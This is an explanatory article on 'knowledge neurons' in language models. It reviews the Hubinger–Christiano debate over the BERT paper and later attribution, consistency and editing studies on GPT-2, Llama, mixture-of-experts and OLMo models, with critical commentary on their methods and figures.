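In May 2021 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger shared the preprint on the AI Alignment Forum, in a post also titled *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. Hubinger called it probably the most exciting machine learning paper of the year so far, and hoped that developers could one day use such methods to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied with a long list of doubts. Hubinger found them reasonable and added a note to the post taking back some of his praise.

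Christiano accepted that changing a handful of neurons can disrupt recall of a fact, but doubted most of the further conclusions. One objection was that BERT still seemed to retain much of its knowledge about a fact without the fact's knowledge neurons. Christiano cited an average drop in probability of 40%, from the preprint; the published version gives 29%. And because a model can be fragile, even a complete failure after zeroing those neurons would not prove that they had contained the knowledge.

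Hubinger answered that finding the first 40% of where a fact is stored would still be progress. But the drop in probability when neurons are removed does not measure what share of the fact they store. In the earlier example of two redundant neurons that contribute equally, removing one lowers the answer's probability by 12%, and removing both lowers it by 88%.

Christiano also doubted that the neurons were specific to one fact. Zeroing them lowered the probability of other correct answers by 0.4%, which Dai and colleagues described as almost no change. Christiano thought this was a large effect from removing about 0.02% of the neurons. Training with dropout, which switches off a random 10% of units at each step, should make a model robust to such losses, but Christiano estimated that removing 10% of the neurons would, at this rate, make correct answers 50 times less likely.

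That estimate looks too high. Five hundred successive drops of 0.4% leave 13% of the original probability, a fall by a factor of seven or eight. BERT also applies dropout to the output of the feed-forward layer, not to its neurons. Judging whether 0.4% is large would require a comparison with the effect of zeroing the same number of random neurons from the same layers.

Dai and colleagues presented the doubling result as support, but Christiano found it slightly awkward for them. Any neurons with a large gradient would produce it, whereas a model that really looked up facts should not gain so much from strengthening a value it had already retrieved. The zeroing result is also somewhat circular, since Dai and colleagues selected neurons for almost the same effect that they then measured, on the same prompts. Christiano suspected that directly searching for the neurons whose removal does the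 most damage would work even better, and that the choice of attribution method hardly mattered.

More generally, Christiano saw no reason for a network to use one neuron per lookup when spreading each fact over many neurons would be far more efficient. Hubinger was also surprised that Dai and colleagues had worked with single neurons instead of combinations, but he took their success as a sign that the effect was real.

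Another commenter pointed to *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a paper from the same month as the preprint. The paper found that many BERT neurons seem to represent one coherent concept on one dataset and a completely different concept on another. The commenter thought that knowledge neurons might be more specialised than the average neuron. The choice of dataset could also explain the difference, since ParaRel's sentences, unlike other text, isolate single relations.

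## Attribution in GPT-2, Llama and larger decoder models

The early debate was about BERT, but most later work on knowledge neurons uses larger decoder models. Researchers have had to adapt the attribution method to these models, and some have replaced it with scores that take less compute.

### Adapting integrated gradients

The simplest way to adapt the method to decoders is to keep the original formula and apply it at the last token of the prompt. The open-source *knowledge neurons* package does this for GPT-type models, and *Darkness Visible* did it for one layer of a decoder, with discouraging results. On average, 7.3 of the 20 highest-scoring neurons on a prompt belonged to a fixed group of 27, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight neurons were in the top 20 on at least 16 of the 20 prompts. The answers to the prompts included "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au", so these neurons can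 hardly be specific to any one answer. The paper calls them routing neurons and reports that they push the model towards function words. The experiment is small, but it suggests that using the method on decoders requires some way of removing neurons that score highly on every prompt.

Answers that span several tokens are another problem. Researchers have added up or averaged the scores over the tokens, or scored only one token. In *Neural Incompatibility*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) used the last useful token of the answer to select neurons in Llama-2-13B. For facts, this can fail to measure recall, since the last token may only complete the spelling. Another option is to turn the question into multiple choice, so that the answer is always a single letter.

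In a gated layer, the activation mᵢ is the product of two factors, so researchers must also choose whether to raise mᵢ itself or one of the factors from zero. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, scaled the factor x · uᵢ from the up-projection and reported that this led to better neurons than scaling the gate factor f(x · gᵢ). In theory the two should give identical scores, because raising either factor evenly from zero while the other stays fixed also raises the product evenly from zero, just as scaling mᵢ directly would. Scaling the gate's input, x · gᵢ, can give different scores because f is curved, which may explain the difference they reported.

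The largest obstacle is the amount of computation. Scaling a whole layer at a time, with 20 steps for each of Llama-7B's 32 layers, takes 640 forward and backward passes per prompt. BERT-base needs 240, and each of its passes involves roughly one sixtieth as many parameters. Scaling Llama-7B's neurons one by one would take 7 million passes per prompt. Chen, Dejl and Toni cut the number of steps to 16 and needed about 120 seconds on three V100 GPUs to process three versions of each question. At that rate, the 253,448 prompts that Dai and colleagues used for BERT would take almost four months.

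### Baselines from altered prompts

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, keep integrated gradients but change the baseline so that one method suits both encoders and decoders. They replace one word of the prompt at a time with a token meant to carry little information (the mask token in an encoder, the end-of-sequence token in a decoder). In a decoder, for example, one altered version of "The capital of Ireland is" has the end-of-sequence token in place of "Ireland". The integral runs from a neuron's activation on the altered prompt, which is the baseline, to its activation on the intact prompt. They then add up the neuron's scores over all the words and divide by the total for its layer.

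With such a baseline, a neuron should score zero if its activation stays the same whichever word is missing. This would remove constant signals like the one Yavuz found in Qwen3. However, the approximation as printed multiplies the average gradient by the full activation instead of its difference from the baseline, so it would still give credit to neurons that don't change. The end-of-sequence token is also an imperfect blank. It usually separates unrelated documents in the training data of GPT-type models, so it may act as a signal to disregard the text before it. Dividing by the layer's total puts all layers on the same scale, but it also lets a neuron in an unimportant layer score as high as one in an important layer.

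Chen, Cao and colleagues tested the method on two multilingual models, m-BERT and m-GPT, with cloze prompts in several languages. Scores differ in size between languages, so they set a separate cut-off for each. To evaluate a set of neurons, they suppressed or enhanced it, then divided the change in the fact's probability by the change for a random fact of a different type. They report that their method located neurons more precisely than earlier methods by this measure. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) also uses integrated gradients to look for neurons that several languages share. It estimates how uncertain a neuron's score is across wordings and languages, and adjusts the score accordingly.

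### A score without gradients

Yu and Ananiadou avoided gradients altogether. Their method needs one forward pass, which supplies the residual stream and all the activations at the last position. For a neuron i, let x be the residual stream just before the neuron's layer adds its output. With w as the correct answer, the score is

Imp(i) = log p(w | x + mᵢvᵢ) − log p(w | x).

Here p(w | x) is the logit-lens probability of w, computed as though no layers followed. The score is positive if the neuron's output makes the answer more probable at that depth.

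The score includes x because the effect of a neuron's output depends heavily on the rest of the stream. In the earlier toy example, a neuron that added 3 to the first token's score and 1 to the others raised that token's probability from 3% to 20%. A neuron that does the same for the fourth token, which starts with the highest score, raises it from 64% to 93%. Both neurons raise their token's score by 2 relative to the others, but the first token gains about 17 percentage points and the fourth gains 29. In log probability, the first token gains more, 1.8 compared with 0.4. A neuron's contribution therefore depends on how probable the answer already is and on which tokens compete with it.

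Yu and Ananiadou used logarithms so that the scores of different components would approximately add up. As a check, they moved in 60 equal steps from the vector that enters the first layer to the final vector. In Llama-7B, the answer's log probability rose almost linearly for the first 40 steps, while the probability rose mostly in the last 20. A score based on plain probability therefore favours neurons in the last layers.

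Unlike integrated gradients, Yu and Ananiadou's score counts only what a neuron contributes directly to the answer and ignores what later layers do with its output. They call the neurons it selects "value neurons". The score also has the same weaknesses as the logit lens.

To test it, they took questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. They kept only prompts for which the correct token was among the model's ten most probable and ranked above other words of its type. This left 1,350 prompts for GPT-2 large and 3,141 for Llama-7B. For each prompt they zeroed the ten feed-forward neurons with the highest scores, then repeated the test with seven other ways of choosing ten neurons. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer.

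| How the ten neurons were chosen | GPT-2 large | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No neurons zeroed | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Increase in log probability | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Log probability from the neuron's output alone | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Increase in probability | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Size of activation, divided by the answer's rank in the projection | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| Answer's rank in the projection | 5.8% | 18.1% |
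| Length of output vector | 7.1% | 21.3% |
| Size of activation times length of output vector | 8.1% | 22.6% |
| Size of activation | 8.6% | 22.9% |

Ten neurons are 0.005% of the feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 large and 0.003% of those in Llama-7B. Zeroing them cut the average probability by 52% in GPT-2 large and 57% in Llama-7B. The change in average log probability suggests a larger difference between the models, since it corresponds to a fall of 60% in GPT-2 large and 81% in Llama-7B.

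The three best scores differ little, which partly supports Christiano's suspicion that the choice of attribution method hardly matters. But a score must take the answer into account. Zeroing the most active neurons even raised the answer's probability, perhaps because many of them promote competing tokens. Yu and Ananiadou compared their score only with others that need no gradients and left gradient-based methods to future work, so their results don't show whether it finds more important neurons than integrated gradients would.

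### Query neurons

A value neuron can promote "Dublin" only if earlier parts of the model activate it. In a plain layer, its activation depends on the inner product of its key k with the residual stream. The residual stream is the sum of the earlier layers' outputs, so this inner product splits into one term for each earlier component. An earlier neuron j at the same position contributes mⱼ(k · vⱼ). Yu and Ananiadou used these terms to score earlier neurons and called the highest-scoring ones query neurons. A query neuron's output can match the keys of neurons that promote "Dublin" without resembling "Dublin" itself.

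Some of the relevant neurons act at other positions, such as at the word "Ireland", and attention has to carry their output to the last token. Yu and Ananiadou therefore divided attention heads into neurons as well. An attention neuron is one column of a head's output matrix, and the matching row of the head's value matrix serves as its key. They found that feed-forward neurons in shallow and middle layers activate attention neurons in middle and deep layers, which in turn activate deep feed-forward neurons that promote the answer.

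Zeroing the 1,000 highest-scoring query neurons in shallow layers, chosen separately for each prompt, lowered the answer's probability by 95% in both models, while zeroing 1,000 random neurons lowered it by about 1%. So the answer depends heavily on neurons that a search restricted to direct contributions would miss. But 1,000 neurons is far more than a few, and random neurons are a weak control, because an early neuron with a large output can have large inner products with many keys, whatever the question. Zeroing the query neurons of a different question would have been a better comparison. The method is also only approximate for Llama, where a neuron's activation is the product of two inner products and doesn't split neatly into a sum.

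Projecting neurons onto the vocabulary produced interpretable tokens for most value neurons but only a few query neurons. A value neuron in layer 29 of GPT-2 large promotes "Chile", "Finland", "Ireland" and other countries. One of the few interpretable query neurons, in layer 7 of Llama-7B, has "Belgium", "Ireland" and "Vienna" among its top tokens, alongside "Kansas" and "wings".

Yu and Ananiadou also counted how many neurons were shared, meaning that they ranked in the top 300 on more than half of the prompts with the same type of answer, such as capitals. On average, 27.6% of value neurons and 15.7% of query neurons were shared in GPT-2 large, compared with 14.1% and 5.2% in Llama-7B. The number varied widely by answer type. In Llama-7B, 95 of the 300 value neurons were shared for months, but only 18 for capitals. There are only twelve months, so many of the month prompts must have had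 the same answer. The larger model seems to reuse fewer neurons across facts, which could mean that its neurons are more specialised or that it has more neurons with similar functions.

### Neurons for multiple-choice questions

Chen, Dejl and Toni returned to integrated gradients to handle questions whose answers are whole phrases. They made each question multiple choice, took the wrong options from other answers in the same domain, and told the model to reply with only a letter. Each question had three versions with different instructions and shuffled options. They added up each neuron's scores over the three versions and kept the neurons that scored more than 0.2 times the highest score.

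That leaves many neurons that promote "A" or "B" on any question. To reduce their influence, Chen, Dejl and Toni multiplied each neuron's score by

log(N / (n + 1)),

where N is the number of questions and n is the number of questions on which the neuron passed the cut. With 552 questions, a neuron that passed on only one has its score multiplied by 5.6, and one that passed on 165 has it multiplied by 1.2. Search engines use a similar formula to give less weight to words that occur in many documents. The last step is to take the 20 neurons with the highest adjusted scores and drop any "common neurons", which passed on more than 30% of the questions. Common neurons promoted option letters, punctuation, month names and words such as "and".

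They tested the method on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-2-7B, with 552 high-school exam questions in six subjects and 600 factual questions in six languages. It selected an average of 12.9 neurons per exam question and 15.2 per factual question. They then doubled or zeroed these neurons' activations and compared the change in the correct answer's probability with the change on random questions from unrelated fields. In the table, a value of 1 means the intervention affected both sets of questions equally.

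| How the neurons were chosen | Exam questions, doubled | Exam questions, zeroed | Six languages, doubled | Six languages, zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.0 | 0.55 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| By activation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Original method, with multiple choice | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| New method, common neurons kept | 2.8 | 1.8 | 10.4 | 8.5 |
| New method | 4.4 | 5.6 | 41.2 | 36.0 |

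On exam questions, the neurons found with the original method affected unrelated questions as much as the question they were found for. Most of the improvement came from removing neurons shared by many questions. A check on Mistral-7B gave consistent results.

However, this improvement partly follows from how the adjustment and the test are defined. The adjustment removes neurons that score highly on many questions, and the test gives higher scores to neurons that have little effect on other questions. The ratio can also be high because the effect on unrelated questions is tiny, even if the effect on the relevant one is not large. Chen, Dejl and Toni also measured how often changing the neurons turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, which is more informative. Zeroing the neurons did so for 18.2% of the exam questions and 24.8% of the questions in six languages, and doubling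 them did so for 12.6% and 16.6%. With random neurons the rate was at most 0.3%. Changing about a dozen neurons was thus enough to flip some answers, but not most.

Multiple choice also changes the task, because the correct answer is already in the prompt. The model only has to recognise "Dublin" among the options, whereas completing "The capital of Ireland is" requires it to recall the word. Li, Pang and colleagues used the same format with models of up to 13 billion parameters. They note that a model may pick the right letter by chance, so they summed each neuron's scores over three versions of each question, with the options in a different order each time.

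### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router selects a few experts for each token and multiplies each expert's output by a weight g. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts Yu and Ananiadou's score by multiplying a neuron's output by its expert's g. A neuron in an unselected expert contributes nothing on that token.

They applied the score to three such models, Qwen1.5-MoE, OLMoE and Mixtral-8x7B. Mixtral has about 47 billion parameters and 3.7 million feed-forward neurons, and it appears to be the largest model in which researchers have attributed facts to single neurons. Li, Wang and colleagues leave open whether models with more than 100 billion parameters show the same patterns. The best-known models of this type are larger than that, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Deconstructing Pre-training*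 that some have reached a trillion parameters.

For each relation, Li, Wang and colleagues took the 100 highest-scoring neurons, found the experts that contained most of them, and switched those experts off. They measured the mean reciprocal rank of the correct answer, which is 1 if it always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. For capitals in Qwen1.5-MoE, this was 0.71 with all experts, 0.68 without the top five and 0.40 without the top ten. For countries' languages in the same model, switching off ten experts lowered it only from 0.94 to 0.92. For capitals in OLMoE, it fell from 1.0 to 0.76, a 24% drop, though the paper's abstract reports 76%. These tests show that some relations depend on particular experts, but they provide little evidence about single neurons, because ten experts in OLMoE contain 10,240 neurons.

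Wang and colleagues came closer to testing neurons. They compared OLMoE with OLMo-7B, a model from the same developer that is dense, meaning it uses all its neurons for every token. They tested 906 subject–object pairs from 12 relations, including capitals, languages and birthplaces. When they masked the highest-scoring 1% of feed-forward neurons, the share of prompts with the correct answer in the top ten fell by 96.2% in OLMo and by 35.5% in OLMoE. They concluded that OLMoE, the mixture-of-experts model, spreads its knowledge over more components.

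This may be right, but the two models differ in other ways too. OLMoE trained on twice as many tokens, from a different mixture of text, and it uses far fewer parameters per token because it runs only eight of the 64 experts in each layer. If Wang and colleagues masked the same neurons on all prompts, many of those neurons may have been idle on any given prompt, and masking an idle neuron has no effect. They also did not mask a random 1% of neurons for comparison, and 1% is a lot of neurons, about 3,500 in OLMo and 10,500 in OLMoE.

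They also followed the top 1% of neurons through training, comparing each checkpoint with the next. From 100,000 training steps on, only 6.1% of the neurons in either checkpoint's top 1% were in both in OLMo, against 25.3% in OLMoE. So in OLMo, the dense model, most of the top neurons changed from one checkpoint to the next. Either the knowledge keeps moving to other neurons, or the ranking is too unstable to show where it is.

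### Whether a few neurons matter

A few neurons can have a large effect in dense decoders, as Dai and colleagues found in BERT. In a further test, Yu and Ananiadou zeroed the 100 highest-scoring feed-forward neurons and the 200 highest-scoring attention neurons for each prompt. The answer's probability fell by 99.2% in GPT-2 large and 99.6% in Llama-7B, compared with 0.14% for random neurons. An appendix gives slightly lower figures, 98.7% and 97.1%. In Llama-7B, 300 neurons are about 0.06% of all feed-forward and attention neurons.

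Neurons outside the top 100 also contribute. For capitals in Llama-7B, the scores of all feed-forward neurons add up to 5.1. The positive scores alone add up to 77.6, so the negative ones total about −72.5. The top 100 neurons have a combined score of 6.3, which is more than the total for all feed-forward neurons but only 8% of the positive sum. For the other types of answer, their share of the positive sum is between 7% and 10%. The scores are not an exact breakdown of the final probability, because the method adds each neuron on its own. Even so, they suggest how 100 neurons can decide the answer while supplying only a small share of the support for it. If thousands of small contributions for and against an answer nearly cancel out, removing a small part of one side is enough to change the result.

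Feed-forward neurons explain only part of how these models recall facts. For capitals, Yu and Ananiadou found that attention layers raised the answer's log probability more than feed-forward layers did, by 6.6 against 1.9 in GPT-2 large and by 5.0 against 4.3 in Llama-7B. Li, Wang and colleagues tested different facts and found that feed-forward layers contributed more in all six of their models, but attention still accounted for 30% to 47% of the total. Zeroing ten attention heads in Llama-7B cut the answer's probability by about 48%, but by only 8.7% for unrelated types of answer.

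The 300-neuron result did not include such a check on unrelated answers, so it is unclear how much of the damage was specific to the question. A test on GPT-2 large in *NEAT* (Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra, 2025) has the same problem. *NEAT* looked for neurons that represent hate speech and zeroed the top ten. The average probability of the correct last word in ten hateful sentences fell to 0.0005%, but the test was not repeated on ordinary sentences, so these may be neurons that GPT-2 needs for any text. Another experiment in the paper, on biographies, did include a comparison. Zeroing a single neuron reduced the share of women whose gender the model resolved correctly from 95% to 14%, while the share for men stayed near 98%. This shows that one neuron can strongly affect the model's choice between two kinds of word, although gender is not a fact about a particular person or place in the sense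 used for knowledge neurons.

The comparison with BERT is not a fair test of whether knowledge becomes more concentrated in larger models. Zeroing about four neurons lowered the answer's probability by 29% in BERT, and zeroing ten lowered it by 57% in Llama-7B. But Dai and colleagues required their neurons to score highly on several wordings of a fact, and BERT got many of the facts wrong. Yu and Ananiadou chose the ten best neurons separately for each prompt, and used only prompts on which the model gave the right answer a higher probability than others of its type. Both choices should make the effect larger. A closer comparison would use Llama neurons that score highly across different wordings, but there may be few of them.

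## Whether a fact uses the same neurons however it is asked

The refinement step in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* assumes that all wordings of a fact share the neurons that express it. If a neuron helps BERT predict "Dublin" after "The capital of Ireland is" but not after "Ireland's capital is", the step tends to discard it as a false positive. To test whether different wordings of a fact use different neurons, researchers have to skip this step and compare the neurons found for each wording.

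### The consistency score

In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared the neurons with high attribution scores for different wordings of the same fact in three decoders. They divided the number of neurons common to all wordings by the number that appear for any wording. For their results, they used a relaxed version that counts a neuron as shared if it appears for more than one wording.

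Suppose three wordings of a fact give the neuron sets {a, b, c}, {b, d, e} and {a, b, f}, which together contain six neurons. Only b is in all three sets, so the strict score is 1/6. Both a and b are in more than one set, so the relaxed score, which is the consistency score used below, is 2/6.

The relaxed version is more forgiving, because a single badly located set can bring the strict score down to zero. But both versions depend on how many neurons each set contains and how many wordings there are. For example, if a fact has a stable core of eight neurons that score highly on every wording, plus 12 others that change each time, the score is 8/32, or 0.25, with two wordings and 8/116, or 0.07, with nine. If a stricter cut removes ten of the 12 changing neurons from each set, the score for nine wordings rises to 8/26, or 0.31. A fact can therefore have a stable core and still get a low score.

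### Overlap in three decoders

Chen and colleagues tested 27,610 facts from ParaRel, the dataset used in the BERT experiments, on LLaMA2-7b, LLaMA3-8b and the smallest GPT-2, which has as many feed-forward neurons as BERT-base. To check that the results didn't depend on one attribution method, they used three: the original method, their own from *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, and an adaptation of sequential integrated gradients, which Enguehard proposed in 2023 for scoring the words of a prompt.

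They called a fact consistent if its score was above a threshold and inconsistent if it was below, and they used two thresholds. One was fixed at 0.1. The other, Otsu's threshold, divides a model's scores into two groups that differ as much as possible, so it varies from model to model.

| | GPT-2 | LLaMA2-7b | LLaMA3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average consistency score, original method | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
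| Inconsistent facts at the fixed threshold, range over the methods | 44–47% | 60–61% | 82–85% |
| Inconsistent by all three methods, fixed threshold | 42% | 55% | 77% |
| Otsu's threshold | about 0.15 | about 0.17 | about 0.08 |
| Inconsistent by all three methods, Otsu's threshold | 53% | 70% | 70% |

The averages in the top row are the average scores of the two groups of facts, weighted by group size. For a typical fact in LLaMA3-8b, about 95% of the neurons found for any wording are found only for that wording.

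The division into two kinds of fact is somewhat artificial. At the fixed threshold, the facts labelled consistent have average scores of only 0.16 to 0.25. Chen makes the same point in slides on *Knowledge Localization*, using a fact that scores 0.15 and counts as consistent although its neurons overlap very little. The highly significant difference in scores that the paper reports between the two groups follows from sorting the facts by score. The data show low overlap for nearly all facts, and no sign of a natural boundary between facts that have fixed neurons and facts that don't.

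In GPT-2, changing one word of a prompt can change which neurons are highlighted for a fact. Replacing "has" with "holds" in a prompt about Christoph Ahlhaus, a German mayor, highlights different neurons. The same replacement in "Suleiman I, who has the position of" highlights similar neurons for the answer "Shah".

### Unstable neurons or an unstable method

Low overlap may also mean that the attribution method is unreliable. *KLoB* (2023), a benchmark for methods that locate knowledge, holds that a good method should give consistent results across wordings. By that standard, a score of 0.05 counts against the method and is only weak evidence about the model. *One Mind, Many Tongues* similarly warns that locating neurons from a single prompt can be inaccurate, because models do much better on some wordings than on others. It recommends using several wordings in several languages.

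The three methods all average gradients along a path, so they are likely to share some errors, and their agreement is not conclusive. The choice of facts may also have lowered the scores. The 27,610 facts make up nearly all of ParaRel, so they include many that a small model doesn't know. When a model doesn't know an answer, there is little reason for the neurons that slightly raise that answer's probability to be the same for every wording.

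*Capability Localization* (2025) offers some evidence that the problem lies with individual facts and not with locating neurons in general. It concluded that individual knowledge cannot be localised, but it reported an overlap of 96.42% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, for neurons that reflect what many examples have in common. The two results come from different procedures, so the contrast is only suggestive.

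### Whether larger models are less consistent

Chen and colleagues concluded that inconsistency grows with model size, and suggested that models with more parameters are more likely to spread a fact over several neurons. Their scores only weakly support this explanation. LLaMA2-7b has more than 50 times as many parameters as GPT-2, yet its average score is only slightly lower, at 0.11 against 0.13. The large drop is between LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b, which are almost the same size.

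Otsu's threshold can't be used to confirm the trend either. Under it, 70% of facts count as inconsistent in each Llama model, but the threshold for LLaMA3-8b is half as high as for the other. Because the threshold adapts to each model's scores, it is a poor basis for comparing models.

Several other differences could explain the drop. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, against 2 trillion for Llama 2, and gave it a vocabulary four times as large, which changes how it splits answers into tokens. LLaMA3-8b also has about 30% more feed-forward neurons. Unlike both Llama models, GPT-2 has plain feed-forward layers without gating. Three models are too few to separate these factors.

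The number of neurons selected for each wording may matter more than any of them, and Chen and colleagues do not report it. If they kept the original threshold of 0.2 times the highest score, a model with many similarly scored neurons would produce larger sets than one where a few neurons stand out. As in the example of the stable core, larger sets can lower the consistency score even if the most important neurons stay the same. A fairer comparison would use the same number of neurons in every model, say the top ten for each wording, and only facts that the model gets right on every wording.

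The comparison does not include BERT, and the original BERT result cannot serve as the small-model baseline because Dai and colleagues tuned their procedure to find a few neurons for each fact that are shared across different wordings.

### Erasing the neurons for one wording

When a method finds different neurons for two wordings of a fact, interventions can help to show whether the wordings use different neurons or the method is unreliable. If both wordings depend on the same group of neurons and the method finds a different part of it each time, erasing the neurons found for one wording should also damage the model's answer to the other.

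Chen and colleagues investigated this by setting the weights of selected neurons to zero. They erased either the neurons for one wording or those for all wordings combined, then tested the model on the original wording, the other wordings and unrelated prompts. They also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. The table shows their results for LLaMA3-8b. The last two rows refer to a selection method explained below.

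| Neurons erased | Type of fact | Success on the original wording | Success on other wordings | Unrelated prompts unaffected | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For one wording | Consistent | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| For one wording | Inconsistent | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Union | Consistent | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Union | Inconsistent | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Consistency-aware | Consistent | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 2% |
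| Consistency-aware | Inconsistent | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

For consistent facts, erasing one wording's neurons worked about as well on the other wordings as on the original. For inconsistent facts, success fell from 0.34 on the original wording to 0.04 on the others. The pattern was the same in GPT-2, where success fell from 0.50 to 0.09, and in LLaMA2-7b, where it fell from 0.36 to 0.11. So the consistency score predicts whether erasing one wording's neurons also works on other wordings, and the low scores cannot be due only to random errors in locating the neurons.

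Even so, erasing the neurons found for one wording in LLaMA3-8b removed the answer to that wording only about a third of the time, so the answer usually depends on more than those neurons. The results also leave open whether the neurons are specific to this fact in this wording or support the wording whatever the fact. A neuron that supports any answer after "holds the position of" would pass the test, since erasing it would affect one wording and leave the others intact. Erasing the same neurons and then asking about other people's positions with the same template would distinguish the two possibilities.

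Erasing the union of neurons for an inconsistent fact worked on more of the other wordings, but it doubled the perplexity of LLaMA3-8b and left only half of the unrelated prompts unaffected. In GPT-2, perplexity tripled. Chen and colleagues took this as evidence that such facts cannot be localised to a few neurons. However, inconsistent facts have larger unions almost by definition, so some of the damage may come from removing more neurons. The right control would be to erase the same number of high-scoring neurons from other facts. Even so, removing one fact's neurons harms the model's handling of ordinary text enough to suggest that the sets include neurons with very general functions.

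Replacing an answer gave similar results. For each selected neuron, Chen and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the old answer's embedding (the vector that represents it) from the weights and added the same multiple of the new answer's embedding. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, success was 0.29 on the original wording and 0.08 on the others. Editing the union raised success on the other wordings to 0.33 and increased perplexity by 93%. After such an edit to make Ahlhaus a general instead of a mayor, the model described a muddled career that included an inspector general's post, naval operations and mayoral positions in two cities.

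### Neurons for queries instead of facts

Based on these results, Chen and colleagues proposed that the neurons are associated with the particular wording of a query, and that attention selects which of them to use. They call this view query localization. Under this view, a fact has one fixed set of neurons only in the special case where different queries about it have the same set.

They tested whether a fact's neurons depend on the query's wording by suppressing or strengthening the neurons found for one wording, then those found for the other wordings. For inconsistent facts, the wording's own neurons had the larger effect on the answer's probability. Neurons common to all the other wordings had the least effect, but inconsistent facts have hardly any of these, so this result is weak evidence. The union of the other wordings' neurons is a more informative comparison, because it usually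 contains many more neurons than the wording's own set and still had less effect.

To study the role of attention, Chen and colleagues identified the prompt positions that received high attention scores in particular attention heads, and called them "knowledge synapses". Weakening or strengthening these scores changed the probability of the answer and the activations of the neurons found for that wording of the question. Changing attention scores picked out for an unrelated fact had less effect. Chen and colleagues also report that the activations of neurons for other wordings, and of randomly chosen neurons, hardly changed.

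These experiments show that the neurons depend on attention. This is expected, because attention has to carry information about the subject to the last token, so weakening it should weaken the neurons whether or not it selects between sets of them. A direct test of selection would transfer the attention pattern from one wording to another and check whether the first wording's neurons become active. In the 2024 version of the paper, Chen and colleagues also report that the same token tends to receive the most attention in different wordings of a fact. They interpret this as a sign that attention focuses on relevant tokens, but it also means that this aspect of attention varies less than the neurons it is supposed to select.

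### Selecting neurons for consistency

Chen and colleagues used their findings to choose better neurons for editing. For each neuron, they computed the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of its scores over all wordings, and combined them as

0.7μ − 0.3σ.

They then kept neurons whose result was more than 0.3 times the highest result. A neuron that scores 0.1 on each of nine wordings has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0, so its result is 0.07. A neuron that scores 0.9 on one wording and 0 on the other eight has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.28, so its result is −0.015 and it is excluded.

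This worked well for inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b. Perplexity rose by only 9%, and success on other wordings was 0.30, compared with 0.04 from erasing one wording's neurons. When 100 facts were edited in sequence, success on other wordings averaged 0.41, compared with 0.08 for neurons chosen from one wording, though both figures varied considerably between runs.

The paper presents this as further support for query localization, but it can also be read as evidence against it. The method favours neurons that score steadily across wordings, much like the refinement step of Dai and colleagues. If the wordings of an inconsistent fact shared no important neurons, the method should fail for that fact. Its success suggests that the wordings do share some, and that the set found from one wording misses them or includes too few to affect the other wordings. The results therefore fit a mixture of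 a few neurons that many wordings use and a larger number that matter only for one or two.

### The same fact in different task formats

Rewording a sentence changes the task only a little. A model may also have to pick Paris from a list, or judge whether "The capital city of France is Paris" is true. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) compared formats including open questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple choice, choosing the incorrect option, judging statements, and questions that need two steps of reasoning. The facts covered five relations: capitals, official languages, landmarks' countries, companies' headquarters and musicians' instruments.

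Instead of computing attribution scores, they searched for the relevant components directly. A mask marks each feed-forward neuron and attention head as selected or not, and training adjusts it for one fact in one format until it meets four criteria as well as possible:

- Zeroing the selected components should reduce the correct answer to chance level (necessity).
- They should be enough to restore the answer when a placeholder such as "xx" replaces "France" in the prompt and the components receive their activations from the intact prompt (sufficiency).
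- Neither intervention should affect the same fact in other formats, or other facts in the same format (specificity).
- The mask should select as few components as possible (sparsity).

They trained each mask on five wordings and tested it on two new ones. In OLMo-2-7B, zeroing the components for a country's official language lowered accuracy in the target format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy changed by at most 8% for the same fact in other formats and for other facts in the same format. Restoring the components' activations recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost to the placeholder. Results were similar in OLMo-2-13B and Gemma-2-9B. In Gemma-2-27B, tested on capitals and languages, accuracy fell by 10% to 93% in the target format and changed by at most 2% elsewhere.

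The masks spare other facts in the same format, so the components can't be neurons that merely support any answer to an open question, a possibility the erasure tests had not ruled out. The test on new wordings also bears on query localization. A mask trained on five wordings still affects two others, which it would not do if every wording had entirely separate neurons. Some components therefore matter for a fact across wordings within a format. However, these prompts share their instructions and answer layout, which makes them more alike than their wording alone would suggest.

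The masks also contain more than a handful of neurons. Random sets of the same size, drawn from the same layers, had an overlap of 0.004, measured as the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either set. This implies that each set contains at most about 0.8% of the model's neurons. In a model with the dimensions of Llama-7B, that would be up to 2,800 neurons, compared with the four or so that Dai and colleagues selected in BERT.

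### Whether training the masks created the separation

For each fact, Elhelo and colleagues trained the masks for different formats one after another and barred each mask from using components that an earlier one had selected, so the masks could not overlap. To check whether this rule caused the separation, they retrained the masks without it. The overlap between two formats was still only 0.05 for neurons and 0.006 for attention heads, and the masks worked about as well. The neuron overlap is more than ten times what would be expected by chance, so the formats seem to share a small core of neurons.

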